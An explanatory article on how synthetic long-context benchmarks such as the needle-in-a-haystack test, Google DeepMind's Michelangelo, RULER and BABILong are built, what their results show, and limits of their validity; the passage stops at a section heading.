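# Synthetic long-context benchmarks: how Michelangelo and similar tests are built, what they show and how far they can be trusted

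## What is a long-context benchmark, and why build one from synthetic tasks?

A long-context benchmark is a standard set of tasks that measures how well a language model uses a very long input, such as a novel, a large codebase or a months-long conversation. In a synthetic benchmark, a computer program generates the tasks, so the designer knows the right answer to each one in advance and can choose its length and difficulty. Google DeepMind's Michelangelo, from 2024, is a well-known example.

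Language models process text as tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The context window is the most tokens a model can take in at once. In late 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo stood out for its window of 128,000 tokens, or about 100,000 words according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well*. Leading models now have windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists one million for the model of that name, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages.

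Most models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. At each step, the model computes a relevance score for every earlier token, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the information stored at those tokens in proportion to their weights. Adding more tokens therefore leaves less weight for a relevant one. Suppose one token's score is 10 higher than every other token's, and all the others are equal. Under the usual conversion (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total), that token receives about 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, but only about 2% among a million. Real models run many of these computations in parallel and in sequence, and training can sharpen the scores, so this arithmetic doesn't predict how well a given model will perform. But it does show how a token can fit in a model's input and still go almost unused.

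A model's window size is the most input it will accept, which is different from how much it can handle well. Mai and Attia also make this distinction in *HELM Long Context*, a Stanford University leaderboard. The leaderboard covers models with windows of 300,000 to 10 million tokens but uses no input above 128,000, so most of the advertised range goes untested. Researchers have sometimes found a wide gap between the input length a model accepts and the length it handles well. In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models with claimed windows of at least 32,000 tokens, and only about half still performed acceptably at 32,000.

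### The needle-in-a-haystack test

A very simple test made this gap a public topic. Greg Kamradt, a developer, ran it on GPT-4 Turbo on 8 November 2023 and on Anthropic's Claude 2.1 on 21 November, and released the code. *Needle In A Haystack* (Kamradt, 2023) describes three steps: put a random statement (the needle) somewhere in a long text (the haystack), ask the model for it, and repeat with many needle depths and text lengths.

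The haystack consisted of essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham, and the needle was a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, a replication on OpenAI's developer forum, describes the rest of the procedure. The experimenters asked the model for the most fun thing to do in San Francisco, told it to answer only from the supplied text, and had a second copy of GPT-4 grade the reply.

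Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show accuracy in a grid of document lengths and needle depths. The GPT-4 Turbo grid covers 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and 15 depths, from the top of the document to the bottom. The Claude 2.1 grid covers 35 lengths, up to 200,000 tokens, and 35 depths, bunched towards the two ends of the document. GPT-4 Turbo's recall began to fall above about 73,000 tokens. Its misses clustered where the needle was between 10% and 50% of the way down (The Decoder puts the start of that range at 7%), and it always found a needle at the very top. Claude 2.1 grew steadily less accurate as length increased. Each cell was based on few trials, and The Decoder judged this test and two similar early ones too small for statistical significance.

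Anthropic then raised Claude 2.1's accuracy from 27% to 98% by starting the model's reply with the words "This is the most relevant sentence in context:", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs*. Anthropic said training had made the model reluctant to base an answer on one sentence that looked out of place. In one trial, engineers inserted a line declaring a "National Needle Hunting Day" into a legal text, and the model declined to recognise the holiday.

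So the 27% measured reluctance as well as recall. This is a problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing the test is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers had to devise tests for things like personality. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, a tape measure gives a person's height directly, but an ability can only be inferred from behaviour on tasks, which always require other abilities too. Validity also depends on how much someone claims from a score. Bean and colleagues find GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics, but they want more justification when people read the scores as a measure of logical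 reasoning.

Another problem with the needle test was that models soon began to pass it. In March 2024 Anthropic reported that its new Claude 3 Opus recalled the needle more than 99% of the time on a harder version of the test, with 30 needle-question pairs and a more varied haystack (AIwire, 2024). Later that year, *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested six leading models at 128,000 tokens, and almost all of them scored at or near the maximum.

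Researchers call this saturation: the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, make the idea precise with two conditions. The top models' scores must lie so close together that chance could explain the differences, and they must lie near the highest score the benchmark allows. (If only the first condition holds, and the models have bunched at 40%, say, the authors speak of stagnation.) The first condition is easy to check by hand. Let one model score 99.5% and another 99% on a test of 400 items. The standard error of a score $s$ on $n$ items is roughly

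$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}},$$

and combining the two errors gives a 95% margin of about 1.2 percentage points on the difference. The half-point gap between the models could easily be luck. By a related index, Akhtar and colleagues rated 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated.

Models had largely mastered the needle test by the time scores saturated, but the task was narrow. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) points out that the question and the needle share words, so a model can succeed by matching vocabulary. Chroma builds retrieval software, so it has some interest in showing the weaknesses of long inputs. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) adds that a single short sentence contains all the evidence, and that this sentence stands out because it is unrelated to the text around it. This fits with AIwire's report that some of Claude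 3 Opus's answers remarked that the needle looked like something a person had inserted. A score of 99% on this test is good evidence that a model can find a conspicuous sentence, but weak evidence that it can do anything harder.

### What a generator buys

Designers could have responded by giving up on artificial tasks. Many made harder ones instead, and the reasons are mostly practical.

To generate a simple retrieval task, a program might draw a random locker number and a random seven-digit code, then write a sentence that links them. It places the sentence at a set depth in other text, which fills the context to a set length, and ends with a question about that locker. It marks the reply by checking whether the seven digits appear in it. Nobody has to find the answer in the context or judge the response. Natural tasks are much harder to mark. Yen and colleagues note, for example, that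 the usual automatic scores for summaries, which count overlapping words, agree poorly with human judgement.

The designer can stretch the same item from 8,000 tokens to 800,000 by changing one number. Adding ten more lockers and trimming the filler to match adds distractors (text that resembles the needle but is not the answer) without changing the length. For experiments, the most important feature of a generator is that it lets the experimenter vary length or complexity while holding the other fixed. Chroma observes that realistic tasks tend to become more complex as they become longer, so when a score drops, it is hard to know which change caused it. A generator can have the same problem if it lengthens an item by adding more material that the model has to process, and not just more filler.

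Random content also prevents a model from relying on what it learned in training, since it can't have learned a locker code that a program has just drawn at random. By contrast, a model may answer a question about a famous novel from its training, without using the copy in its context. Renaming the characters does little to prevent this. When Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from novels that another benchmark had disguised in this way, it recognised the originals and identified the changed names.

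For the same reason, a generator helps against contamination, the leak of test items into training data. Bean and colleagues mention procedurally generated tasks as one way to keep a benchmark fresh. New items also take little effort to produce, so a designer can build test sets large enough to reduce the standard error. Hsieh and colleagues generated 500 examples per task at each length.

It is less clear how well newly generated items protect a benchmark. A new locker code stops a model from reciting a memorised answer, but every item is built the same way, so a developer who has the generator can produce as much practice material as training requires. Akhtar and colleagues found low saturation among the fully synthetic benchmarks in their sample, but those benchmarks were also recent. Older benchmarks in the sample tended to be more saturated, so age alone may explain the result. Keeping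 test items private made no measurable difference to saturation, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

### Questions that people write

The drawback of this control is that the text and questions are unlike anything a user would bring. Random codes have no plot, argument or ambiguity. Someone who gives a model a long report usually wants to know whether the report's conclusions follow or what it leaves out, and often can't name the words to look for.

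NoCha, a benchmark by Karpinska and colleagues, uses real novels instead of synthetic tasks. They recruited people who had recently read novels for their own reasons, mostly books from 2023 or 2024, and had them write pairs of claims about each book, one true and one nearly identical but false. The model receives the whole novel and judges one claim at a time. It earns credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing scores 25%. The set holds 1,001 pairs on 67 books. In a sample of 121 pairs, annotators judged that 48% required reasoning over the entire book and 12% could be settled from a sentence or two. The task is easy for people who have read the book, and readers who had not written the claims agreed with 148 of 152 labels.

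A programmer can't produce claims like these with a template, but the readers wrote only about six to ten pairs an hour, and the data cost $3,330. The novels run from 49,000 to 336,000 tokens, and nobody can lengthen one to a million without making it a different book. Other natural documents are shorter. The longest in GovReport, a collection of government reports used in summarisation research, is 33,000 tokens, according to Yen and colleagues. The NoCha team couldn't release the full set because of copyright, and also wanted to keep the items out of training data. Two of Google's models refused to label about 48% of the cases, probably because of copyright filters. The test also depends on recently published books, so once models have trained on the books of 2024 and their reviews, the team has to find new books and new readers.

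In return, such a benchmark has a better claim to external validity, the extent to which test results carry over to real documents and real work. (Bean and colleagues divide this into "ecological" and "predictive" validity.) Synthetic scores can fail to carry over. Hsieh and colleagues recorded 100% for GPT-4 Turbo on the basic needle test at 128,000 tokens, but on NoCha it judged 40.2% of the pairs correctly. The two teams used different versions of the model, so the comparison isn't exact, and finding one sentence was never a plausible substitute for following a plot. Still, the needle score would have badly misled a publisher who relied on it to choose GPT-4 Turbo for checking manuscripts.

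Harder synthetic tasks might be better stand-ins for realistic ones. Hsieh and colleagues designed RULER's tasks in that hope, but could not check it because they lacked realistic tasks that were easy to score. They advised readers not to prefer RULER to more realistic tests such as NoCha. Yen and colleagues compared synthetic tasks with realistic ones and concluded that synthetic tasks do not reliably predict how models perform in applications.

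## How does Michelangelo work, and what did it find?

By 2024 models had largely mastered the needle test, and researchers at Google DeepMind built Michelangelo to test whether a model can both find things in a long input and reason over it. Kiran Vodrahalli, one of the researchers, said in VentureBeat's *DeepMind's Michelangelo benchmark reveals limitations of long-context LLMs* that models could already solve some harder problems when the input was short, and the team wanted to know whether they could still do so when it was long.

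The name refers to the sculptor's saying that the statue is already inside the marble and he only has to chisel away the excess. According to *Testing long-context LLMs beyond retrieval tasks* (bdtechtalks, 2024), a model taking the test has a similar job, because it has to work out how the pieces of a long text fit together, and finding isolated facts isn't enough.

Michelangelo (Vodrahalli et al.) argues that models could often pass earlier reasoning tests by retrieving facts from the text or remembering them from training. Suppose a test supplies long biographies of two people and asks which of them was born first. A model may already know both dates, and if it doesn't, it can look them up in the text and answer without reasoning over the whole of it. Michelangelo calls this short-circuiting.

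*Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues, 2026) borrows two more of Michelangelo's design rules for a benchmark in seven languages. The first is that surface cues should not give away which parts of the text matter, a rule that Kamradt's conspicuous sentence about a sandwich breaks. The second is that the tasks should be "minimal yet orthogonal", meaning a small set in which each task tests a different ability, with as little overlap as possible.

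### Latent Structure Queries

Michelangelo's tasks follow a framework called Latent Structure Queries (LSQ). The context contains a stream of updates to a structure, such as a list, mixed with irrelevant text. The model must answer a question about the resulting structure. The structure is "latent" because its final form never appears in the text, so the model has to build it from the updates.

A model can answer the locker task by finding the right sentence, but no single line contains the answer to an LSQ task, because each update changes the result of the previous ones.

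A little notation makes the design easier to see. Let $s_0$ be the starting structure and $u_1, \dots, u_k$ the relevant updates, so that

$$s_i = u_i(s_{i-1}).$$

The question asks for some property of the final structure, $q(s_k)$. A filler line $f$ changes nothing, which means that $f(s) = s$ for every structure $s$. If an update takes $a$ tokens on average and a filler line takes $b$, a context with $k$ updates and $m$ filler lines has a length of about

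$$L = ka + mb.$$

The designer can therefore set $k$ and $L$ separately. If every line takes 10 tokens, a context with 20 updates and 780 filler lines is 8,000 tokens long. Raising the filler to 79,980 lines makes it 800,000 tokens long, with still only 20 updates to apply. The designer can also keep the length at 8,000 tokens and use 200 updates and 600 filler lines. If a model does well on the first version but badly on the second, the extra text caused the drop; if it does badly on the third, the extra updates did.

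VentureBeat lists this separate control of length and complexity among the main differences between LSQ and other approaches. But this control works only if the filler is inert, and Michelangelo's first task shows how hard that is to achieve.

### Latent List

In Latent List, the program generates a Python list and a long sequence of operations on it, some of them redundant or irrelevant. The model has to determine the list's final state. The task isolates state tracking, the ability to keep track of something as it changes.

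Here is a small example of the same kind:

| Operation | List afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | [3, 1, 2] |
| Append 5 | [3, 1, 2, 5] |
| Reverse | [5, 2, 1, 3] |
| Remove the last item | [5, 2, 1] |

If the question asks for the sum of the list, the answer is 8. Neither 8 nor the list [5, 2, 1] appears in the instructions, so a model can't simply look up the answer. A model that overlooks the reversal ends with [3, 1, 2], and one that performs the last two operations in the wrong order ends with [2, 1, 3]. Both of these lists add up to 6.

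The choice of question also matters, because both of those mistakes leave a list of three items, so asking for the list's length wouldn't reveal them. Running the code gives the right answer to any question about the list, however long the program is.

The designer can then lengthen the example with lines that make no difference to the result:

```python
a = [3, 1, 2]
print("Checking the log")
a.append(5)
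a.append(9)
a.pop()
a.reverse()
print("Still running")
a.reverse()
a.reverse()
a.pop()
```

The list still ends as [5, 2, 1]. Two of the new lines print a message without changing the list. The other four form two pairs that cancel out. One pair appends 9 and immediately removes it, and the other reverses the list twice.

Chroma notes that operations that cancel each other lowered performance on Latent List more than print statements did. This makes sense because a model can ignore a print statement based on that line alone. To ignore an append, it has to detect that the next line undoes it, or else carry out both. The designer still counts three relevant updates, but a model that works through the code line by line now performs seven.

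The designer faces a trade-off. Print statements add length without adding work, but they make the real operations easy to pick out, as the sandwich sentence was. Cancelling operations hide the real ones better, but they make the task harder as it gets longer, which the framework was meant to prevent.

Hengle and colleagues measured the effect of filler in their own benchmark, where the model answers questions about who went where and carried what. Accuracy averaged 72% with filler that resembled the relevant sentences, 74% with ordinary text and 75% with random noise. The differences are small, but the inputs in this comparison were only 2,000 to 12,000 tokens long, and none of the filler could change the answer even temporarily, as an extra append does.

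### Multi-round coreference resolution

Michelangelo's second task, multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR), uses natural language. Coreference resolution means working out what an expression such as "the second poem" refers to. Mai and Attia point out that Google had already introduced the task in its Gemini 1.5 report.

The context is a long conversation in which a user keeps asking a language model for pieces of writing, and some of the requests are similar. The user might ask for a poem about rain, then an essay about bridges, a riddle about rain, a second poem about rain and, many turns later, a third. At the end, the model has to reproduce one of its replies, such as the second poem about rain.

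Searching for "rain" here would find four replies, three poems and a riddle. The model must ignore the riddle, work out the order of the poems and reproduce the second without mixing in lines from the others. If it finds all three poems but loses track of their order, it can only guess, with a one-in-three chance of being right. Michelangelo describes the task as measuring the ability to understand order, tell similar drafts apart and reproduce a given passage. In LSQ terms, the hidden structure is an ordered list of replies, and each turn adds one to it.

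The generator has the exact text of the correct reply, so the model's answer can be compared with it directly. OpenAI MRCR, an open and harder version of the task, scores answers by how closely they match the correct reply.

Google DeepMind's *Evals*, a catalogue of the company's benchmarks, describes a later version, MRCR v2, as a simple reasoning task of fixed complexity. It is meant to test length generalisation, or whether a skill that works on short inputs still works on long ones. The catalogue recommends it for models working without tools. A model that can run code could search the transcript for matching requests and count them, so its score would be a poor measure of how well it reads.

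Researchers disagree about whether MRCR goes beyond retrieval. Google DeepMind says it does. Mai and Attia class it as a retrieval test, like the needle test but harder, because the model needs information from several places. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *OOLONG*, take a middle position. In their comparison of benchmarks, they say MRCR requires multi-step reasoning and some work with numbers, and has distractors that resemble the target. But they judge its questions unrealistic, since people rarely ask for the second of several poems on a subject, and they note that a model doesn't need the whole input to answer.

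Much of this disagreement is about what "retrieval" means. The model has to count over only a handful of turns, can ignore everything else, and finishes by copying. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can keep similar passages apart and in order, but little evidence that it can combine what they say, because the task doesn't require that.

### I don't know

The third task is called IDK, short for "I don't know". The model receives a long story and multiple-choice questions about it. The story contains the answers to some of the questions, and for the rest the right choice is "I don't know". For example, a story might mention green shutters and say that a baker paints her front door, without giving the door's colour. If a question asks for that colour and offers green, blue, red and "I don't know", a model that tends to pick a definite answer may choose green because of the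 shutters.

This tests an ability that the needle test doesn't. A model can stop looking once it finds the answer to a question, but it has to consider the whole story to establish that the answer is missing.

Scores on such a task need careful reading, because they combine two abilities. Let $p$ be the share of questions without an answer in the story, $r$ the model's accuracy on the other questions, and $d$ the rate at which it correctly says "I don't know". Its overall accuracy is

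$$(1-p)\,r + p\,d.$$

If half the questions have no answer, a model that always says "I don't know" scores 50%. So does a model that answers every answerable question correctly but never says "I don't know". Only separate figures for $r$ and $d$ would distinguish the second model, which reads the context very well, from the first, which doesn't need to read it at all.

Training also affects how willing a model is to decline to answer. Such reluctance hurt Claude 2.1 on the needle test but can help on IDK. In 2025 Chroma gave models a needle surrounded by four distractors and found that Anthropic's Claude models invented answers least often. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in particular tended to say they could find no answer. OpenAI's GPT models gave confident wrong answers most often. Models trained to be cautious will probably score higher on IDK even if they read no better than others.

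Hengle and colleagues' benchmark includes similar questions, where the text leaves the answer uncertain. They tested mainly Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and describe these questions as the hardest category, but their detailed results don't consistently support this. With English text and a prompt to reason step by step, accuracy was 44% at 16,000 tokens, 38% at 32,000, 4% at 64,000 and 30% at 128,000. Accuracy on questions that required the model to chain several facts together was lower at three of those four lengths, and fell steadily from 30% to 8%. A steady loss of ability with length can't fully explain the recovery from 4% to 30% on the uncertain questions. How readily the model gave a definite answer probably changed as well.

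### The 2024 results

The Google DeepMind team tested ten leading models of the time, including versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude, on inputs of up to a million tokens. Gemini models did best on the MRCR task, GPT models on the Latent List task, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the IDK task.

This split is some evidence that the tasks are orthogonal, as the designers intended. If all three measured one general skill at handling long inputs, the same model family would probably have led on all of them. But the split could have other causes. Google had invented MRCR and used it for an earlier report, so its developers had known the task for longer than their competitors. Claude's lead on IDK may be partly due to caution.

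Every model did much worse as the reasoning became more complex. Vodrahalli also said that the models had different strengths at different context lengths, but that all of them showed an "initial drop in performance on long reasoning tasks", which suggests that the losses began early in the range of lengths and not just near the limit of the context window.

Michelangelo concludes that leading models have room to improve on all three tasks. Vodrahalli also expected performance in practical use to fall with length when a model had to connect many scattered facts and couldn't rely on its training, especially if the documents held a lot of irrelevant material. He expected models to keep doing well when everything they needed was in one place. Michelangelo's results fit these predictions but don't confirm them, because its tasks use generated material rather than real business documents.

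Newer generations have since replaced all ten models, so the rankings are now of historical interest only. The tasks have lasted longer, though unevenly. At the time of the interview, the researchers still hoped to make them available to others. MRCR has spread most widely, although it is the task closest to retrieval and the benchmark was meant to go beyond retrieval. Mai and Attia, who collected the long-context results that developers had published for their models, list only the MRCR part of Michelangelo for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google DeepMind's catalogue includes MRCR v2 but neither Latent List nor IDK.

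### State tracking after Latent List

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) has since presented six state-tracking tasks, three of them closely related to Latent List. The paper describes earlier synthetic tests, including Michelangelo, as limited to retrieval, and says it is the first to study state tracking in long contexts. "Limited to retrieval" is a fair description of MRCR but not of Latent List, which requires exactly what the paper defines as state tracking, computing an outcome by applying a series of transformations to a starting state.

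LEAPS makes its tasks longer by adding more operations, whereas Latent List can add filler around a fixed number of operations. One LEAPS task is a version of the game in which someone hides balls under cups and moves the cups around. There are 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls. The program repeatedly picks a random table and swaps two of its cups. The final question is where the three balls on one table are.

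Only about one swap in a hundred involves that table, so much of the input is irrelevant. But longer inputs also contain more relevant swaps. If each swap takes 15 tokens and we ignore the lines that set out the starting positions, an input of 8,000 tokens contains about 5 swaps on that table, and one of 512,000 tokens contains about 340. A lower score on the longer input could therefore come from the extra irrelevant text or from the extra relevant swaps.

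In a related task, a model tracks piles of coins as a program adds, removes and swaps them. In the first version, additions and removals were equally likely, so they tended to cancel out over time. A model could do very well by ignoring every operation and repeating each pile's starting count. The team fixed this by giving each pile its own random tendency to grow or shrink.

Even so, repeating the starting numbers remained hard to beat. The researchers tested leading models from mid-2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 items per task with inputs of 512,000 tokens. The models scored nearly perfectly on retrieval tasks, but on the cups, the coins and a simulated stock market they often did no better than a naive strategy, and sometimes did worse. For the cups, the naive strategy is random guessing, which places each ball correctly one time in five.

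The models had to do this without running code, although a short program would solve all three tasks. Yen and colleagues imposed this rule because many real situations can't be reduced to a script. They also limited how much the open models could write before answering, usually to about 16,000 extra tokens. One of them, a Qwen 3.5 model, wrote out the cup swaps one at a time and reached the limit before answering. The limit and the model's strategy contributed to that failure, so it can't be attributed to memory alone. However, scores mostly stopped improving when the team raised the limit to 32,000 tokens.

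## How are multi-hop tasks built out of simple retrieval?

Researchers have also made harder tests by keeping the form of the needle test and adding one complication at a time. RULER, which Hsieh and colleagues built at NVIDIA, is the best-known example. Most of its needles follow one pattern: "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345." Here "long-context" is a key and 12345 is its value. The question at the end of the text gives the key, and the model must return the value.

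Three of RULER's tasks use a single key and value, which makes them versions of the needle test. The first hides a number among a few sentences repeated many times, and the second hides it in Paul Graham's essays. The third replaces the number with a 32-digit identifier, which is harder to copy exactly.

Adding more keys creates needles that the model can mistake for the right one. In one task, the text holds four needles with different keys, and the question asks about only one of them. In two more, the whole haystack consists of needles, so the right one no longer stands out from ordinary text. Adding more values tests completeness, since four needles share a key and the model has to return all four numbers. Another task tests completeness by asking about four keys at once. *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps* (2024) argues that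 retrieving several needles isn't difficult, because the job splits into independent searches.

Hsieh and colleagues tested both complications on Yi-34B, an open model with a claimed window of 200,000 tokens. At 256,000 tokens, filling the haystack with needles lowered its score by about 40 percentage points. Raising the number of keys in the question from one to eight lowered it by about 15. When Yi failed in the haystack of needles, it often returned a value located near the correct one, as if it had found only the approximate position.

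The full benchmark has 13 tasks in four groups:

| Group | Tasks | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 8 | Find one value (three versions); find one value among needles with other keys (three versions); find four values of one key; find the values of four keys |
| Multi-hop tracing | 1 | List all five variables in a chain |
| Aggregation | 2 | List the ten most common words in a list; list the three most frequent made-up words in a text |
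| Question answering | 2 | Answer a question from one passage, or by combining passages, with irrelevant passages all around |

The team started with 18 candidate tasks, ran eight open models on them, and dropped tasks whose scores correlated with those of another task in the same group. The four groups stayed distinct, which is some evidence that tracing a chain tests more than retrieval.

### Variable tracking, step by step

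The tracing task is called variable tracking. The program scatters lines like these through a long stretch of filler:

```
VAR A = 40721
VAR B = VAR A
VAR C = VAR B
VAR D = VAR C
VAR E = VAR D
```

The question asks for every variable with the value 40721. Searching for that number turns up only the first line, which gives A. The model then has to look for a line that mentions A, which gives B, and so on down to E. This is what makes the task multi-hop: the model can't know what to look for next until it has found the previous line. Finding four magic numbers has no such order, because the question gives all the search terms at the start. (OpenAI's GraphWalks applies the same idea to a whole network of links instead of a single chain.)

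The designer can make the task harder by adding hops or chains. A second chain, starting from a different number, adds plausible but wrong variables. Yi got worse with either change, sometimes returning variables from the wrong chain and sometimes returning nothing.

RULER's standard version is easier than this description suggests, because it has four hops but only one chain. Apart from those in a worked example at the start of the prompt, every variable in the text therefore belongs in the answer, and a model could list them all without following any links. The prompt also includes the opening of the answer, which states the number of variables and leaves the model to fill in their names. *Learning how to Forget* (2026), which reuses RULER's generator, prints this wording.

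Hsieh and colleagues ended each prompt with the first words of the answer so that models would reply at once, without refusing or explaining. A model then has to trace the chain without writing out its steps. *LoongRL* (2025) kept the phrase for ordinary models but removed it for those trained to reason in writing, and let those models produce up to 8,192 tokens before scoring the answer. Scores from the two procedures aren't strictly comparable, even though both are called RULER scores.

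RULER's scoring is also lenient. It gives credit for the share of expected items that appear in the reply, so a model that finds A, B, C and D but misses E scores 80%.

### Counting over the whole text

In the aggregation tasks, the evidence is spread over the entire input. For the common-words task, the program builds a list in which ten words appear 30 times each and all the others appear three times each. Longer lists contain more different rare words. For the frequent-words task, the program draws made-up words so that the frequency of the $k$-th most common one is proportional to $1/k^2$. It replaces the most common word with noise, so the correct answers are the words ranked second, third and fourth.

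By this rule, the fourth-ranked word makes up about 3.8% of the text and the fifth about 2.4%, or roughly 380 and 240 occurrences in a text of 10,000 words. A model can tell them apart with only a rough estimate of how often each appears. When Hsieh and colleagues made the frequencies more even, Yi began to choose the wrong words.

Some failures had little to do with counting. At 128,000 tokens, more than 80% of Yi's answers on the common-words task repeated the worked example from the start of the prompt. Mistral 7B, another open model, sometimes answered with words such as "the" and "an", which are common in English but were not among the most common words in the list.

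### What counts as an effective length

RULER's most widely used idea is effective context length, the longest input at which a model still passes a stated threshold. Hsieh and colleagues took the threshold from Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta with a window of only 4,000 tokens. Its average over the 13 tasks at that length was 85.6%. If $S(L)$ is a model's average score at length $L$, then

$$L_{\text{eff}} = \max\{L : S(L) > 85.6\%\}.$$

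These are some of the 2024 results, with the longest test at 128,000 tokens:

| Model | Claimed window | Score at 4K | Score at 32K | Score at 128K | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | 96.7 | 95.9 | 94.4 | over 128K |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 96.6 | 93.2 | 81.2 | 64K |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 96.5 | 94.8 | 66.6 | 64K |
| Qwen2 72B | 128K | 96.9 | 94.1 | 53.7 | 32K |
| Llama 3 70B, extended by GradientAI | 1M | 95.1 | 85.4 | 72.1 | 16K |
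| LWM 7B | 1M | 82.3 | 69.1 | 65.0 | under 4K |

Gemini was the only model to stay above the threshold at every length tested. The others had nearly perfect scores on the plain needle test, so the added complications revealed differences that the plain test did not.

A model's effective length depends heavily on the threshold used to define it. GradientAI's model missed the threshold by 0.2 points at 32,000 tokens, a gap small enough to be luck, and that halved its effective length. LWM was mediocre at every length, but it lost only 17 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, while Qwen2 lost 43. The threshold still makes LWM look like the worst failure in the table, with an effective length under 4,000 tokens and a claimed window of a million. If the rule had been that a model must keep 70% of its own score at 4,000 tokens, LWM would have passed at 128,000 and Qwen2 would have failed.

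Averaging also gives retrieval most of the weight, because eight of the 13 tasks are retrieval tasks. A model with perfect scores on those eight would pass with an average of 63% on the other five. A model that scored zero on variable tracking and 100% on the other 12 tasks would average 92.3%.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) describes a memory system that lets existing models work with more text than they could otherwise hold. On Llama 3.1 8B at 128,000 tokens, it scored a point higher on RULER overall than the model's ordinary attention. It gained about ten points on the tasks with several values or several keys in the question, but lost ground on variable tracking. The average hides that loss, which would matter to someone choosing a system to follow cross-references through a contract.

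### RULER since 2024

RULER's generator can still produce longer inputs, and *MiniMax-01* (2025) used it at up to a million tokens. But *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, describes RULER as largely saturated for leading models, meaning that its tasks no longer separate them well.

The question-answering tasks may be an exception. *Merlin* (2026), a paper about software that removes duplicate text from prompts, reports that a Gemini model scored 100% at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens on the hardest of the tasks with several keys, where the haystack consists entirely of paired identifiers. On questions that require combining passages, a Claude model scored 76% and 74% at those lengths, and GPT-5.1 scored 76% at the shorter one. Each test had 50 questions, so these three scores each have a standard error of about six points. Claude's score barely changed when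 the length doubled, so the lost points probably have more to do with the questions, or with a scorer that looks for an exact string, than with the amount of text.

Aggregation also becomes hard again when the task requires more than finding the most common words. In OOLONG, models must analyse many separate pieces of a text and combine the results. On its synthetic part, Bertsch and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 90.9% at 8,000 tokens to 62.4% at 128,000, and GPT-5's from 85.6% to 46.4%.

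### BABILong: small stories inside large books

Variable tracking tests chains in their simplest form, while *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) uses chains of events in simple stories. The stories come from bAbI, a set of 20 toy reasoning tasks that predates today's language models by years. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015) explains that some bAbI questions need one supporting fact and others need two or three. For instance, to say where the football is, a reader has to combine the fact that John is in the playground with the fact that he picked up the football.

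BABILong takes a story about people walking into rooms and picking things up, and places its sentences, in their original order, between sentences from old books. The books often describe similar actions, so the story stands out less than a magic number does. The published sets go up to 10 million tokens.

Requiring more supporting facts makes the task harder. With no book text added, the median model scored 99% with one fact, 64% with two and 38% with three. Much of the difficulty is therefore present even when the input is short.

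The fall from 99% to 38% reflects longer stories and trickier questions as well as extra hops, though. According to *What's my model inside of?* (2024), the bAbI stories average 6 sentences for one supporting fact, about 16 for two and 52 for three. The questions also change, from where a person is, to where an object is, to where an object was before it reached some other place.

Kuratov and colleagues counted 85% accuracy as satisfactory, while noting that the right threshold depends on the use. When a question required one supporting fact, most models met this threshold only up to 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B met it up to 16,000, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and the largest Qwen 2.5 model up to 64,000. With two facts, only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro met it without any book text, and no model did with book text added. With three facts, the best scores were below 80%. The paper's main claim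 is that popular models effectively use only 10–20% of their context. This figure summarizes when accuracy drops below the chosen threshold, and doesn't mean that a model ignores the other 80–90% of the text.

The team also tried retrieval-augmented generation, in which a separate search program picks out relevant passages and gives only those to the model. Accuracy was about 60% at every length when the question needed one fact, but worse than random guessing when it needed two or three. If the question is where the milk is, a search for similar sentences will find the one in which Mary picks up the milk, but will probably miss the one in which she walks to the hallway, because that sentence doesn't mention milk. The same problem would arise with variable tracking, where the question resembles only the first line of the chain.

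Small models trained on the task did far better than GPT-4. One had 137 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and carried a memory from one segment of text to the next. After training on inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, it kept high accuracy on single-fact questions at 10 million tokens, and a variant reached 50 million. This proves that the tasks are solvable, but it isn't evidence that such a small model would do well on questions about real books. Kuratov and colleagues point out that bAbI uses few names and objects, so a trained model can quickly learn which words mark a sentence as part of the story.

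The BABILong paper also compared BABILong and RULER with MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge with short questions. Across models, average RULER scores had a correlation of 0.93 with MMLU scores. BABILong's correlation over the same lengths was 0.44, though it was higher when the stories had no book text around them. RULER's average may therefore have ranked the models of 2024 largely by general ability, while BABILong may have measured something that changes with length. But the high correlation doesn't prove that RULER fails to measure long-context ability, because the developers with the best models may have been good at improving both general and long-context ability.

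### The same stories in seven languages

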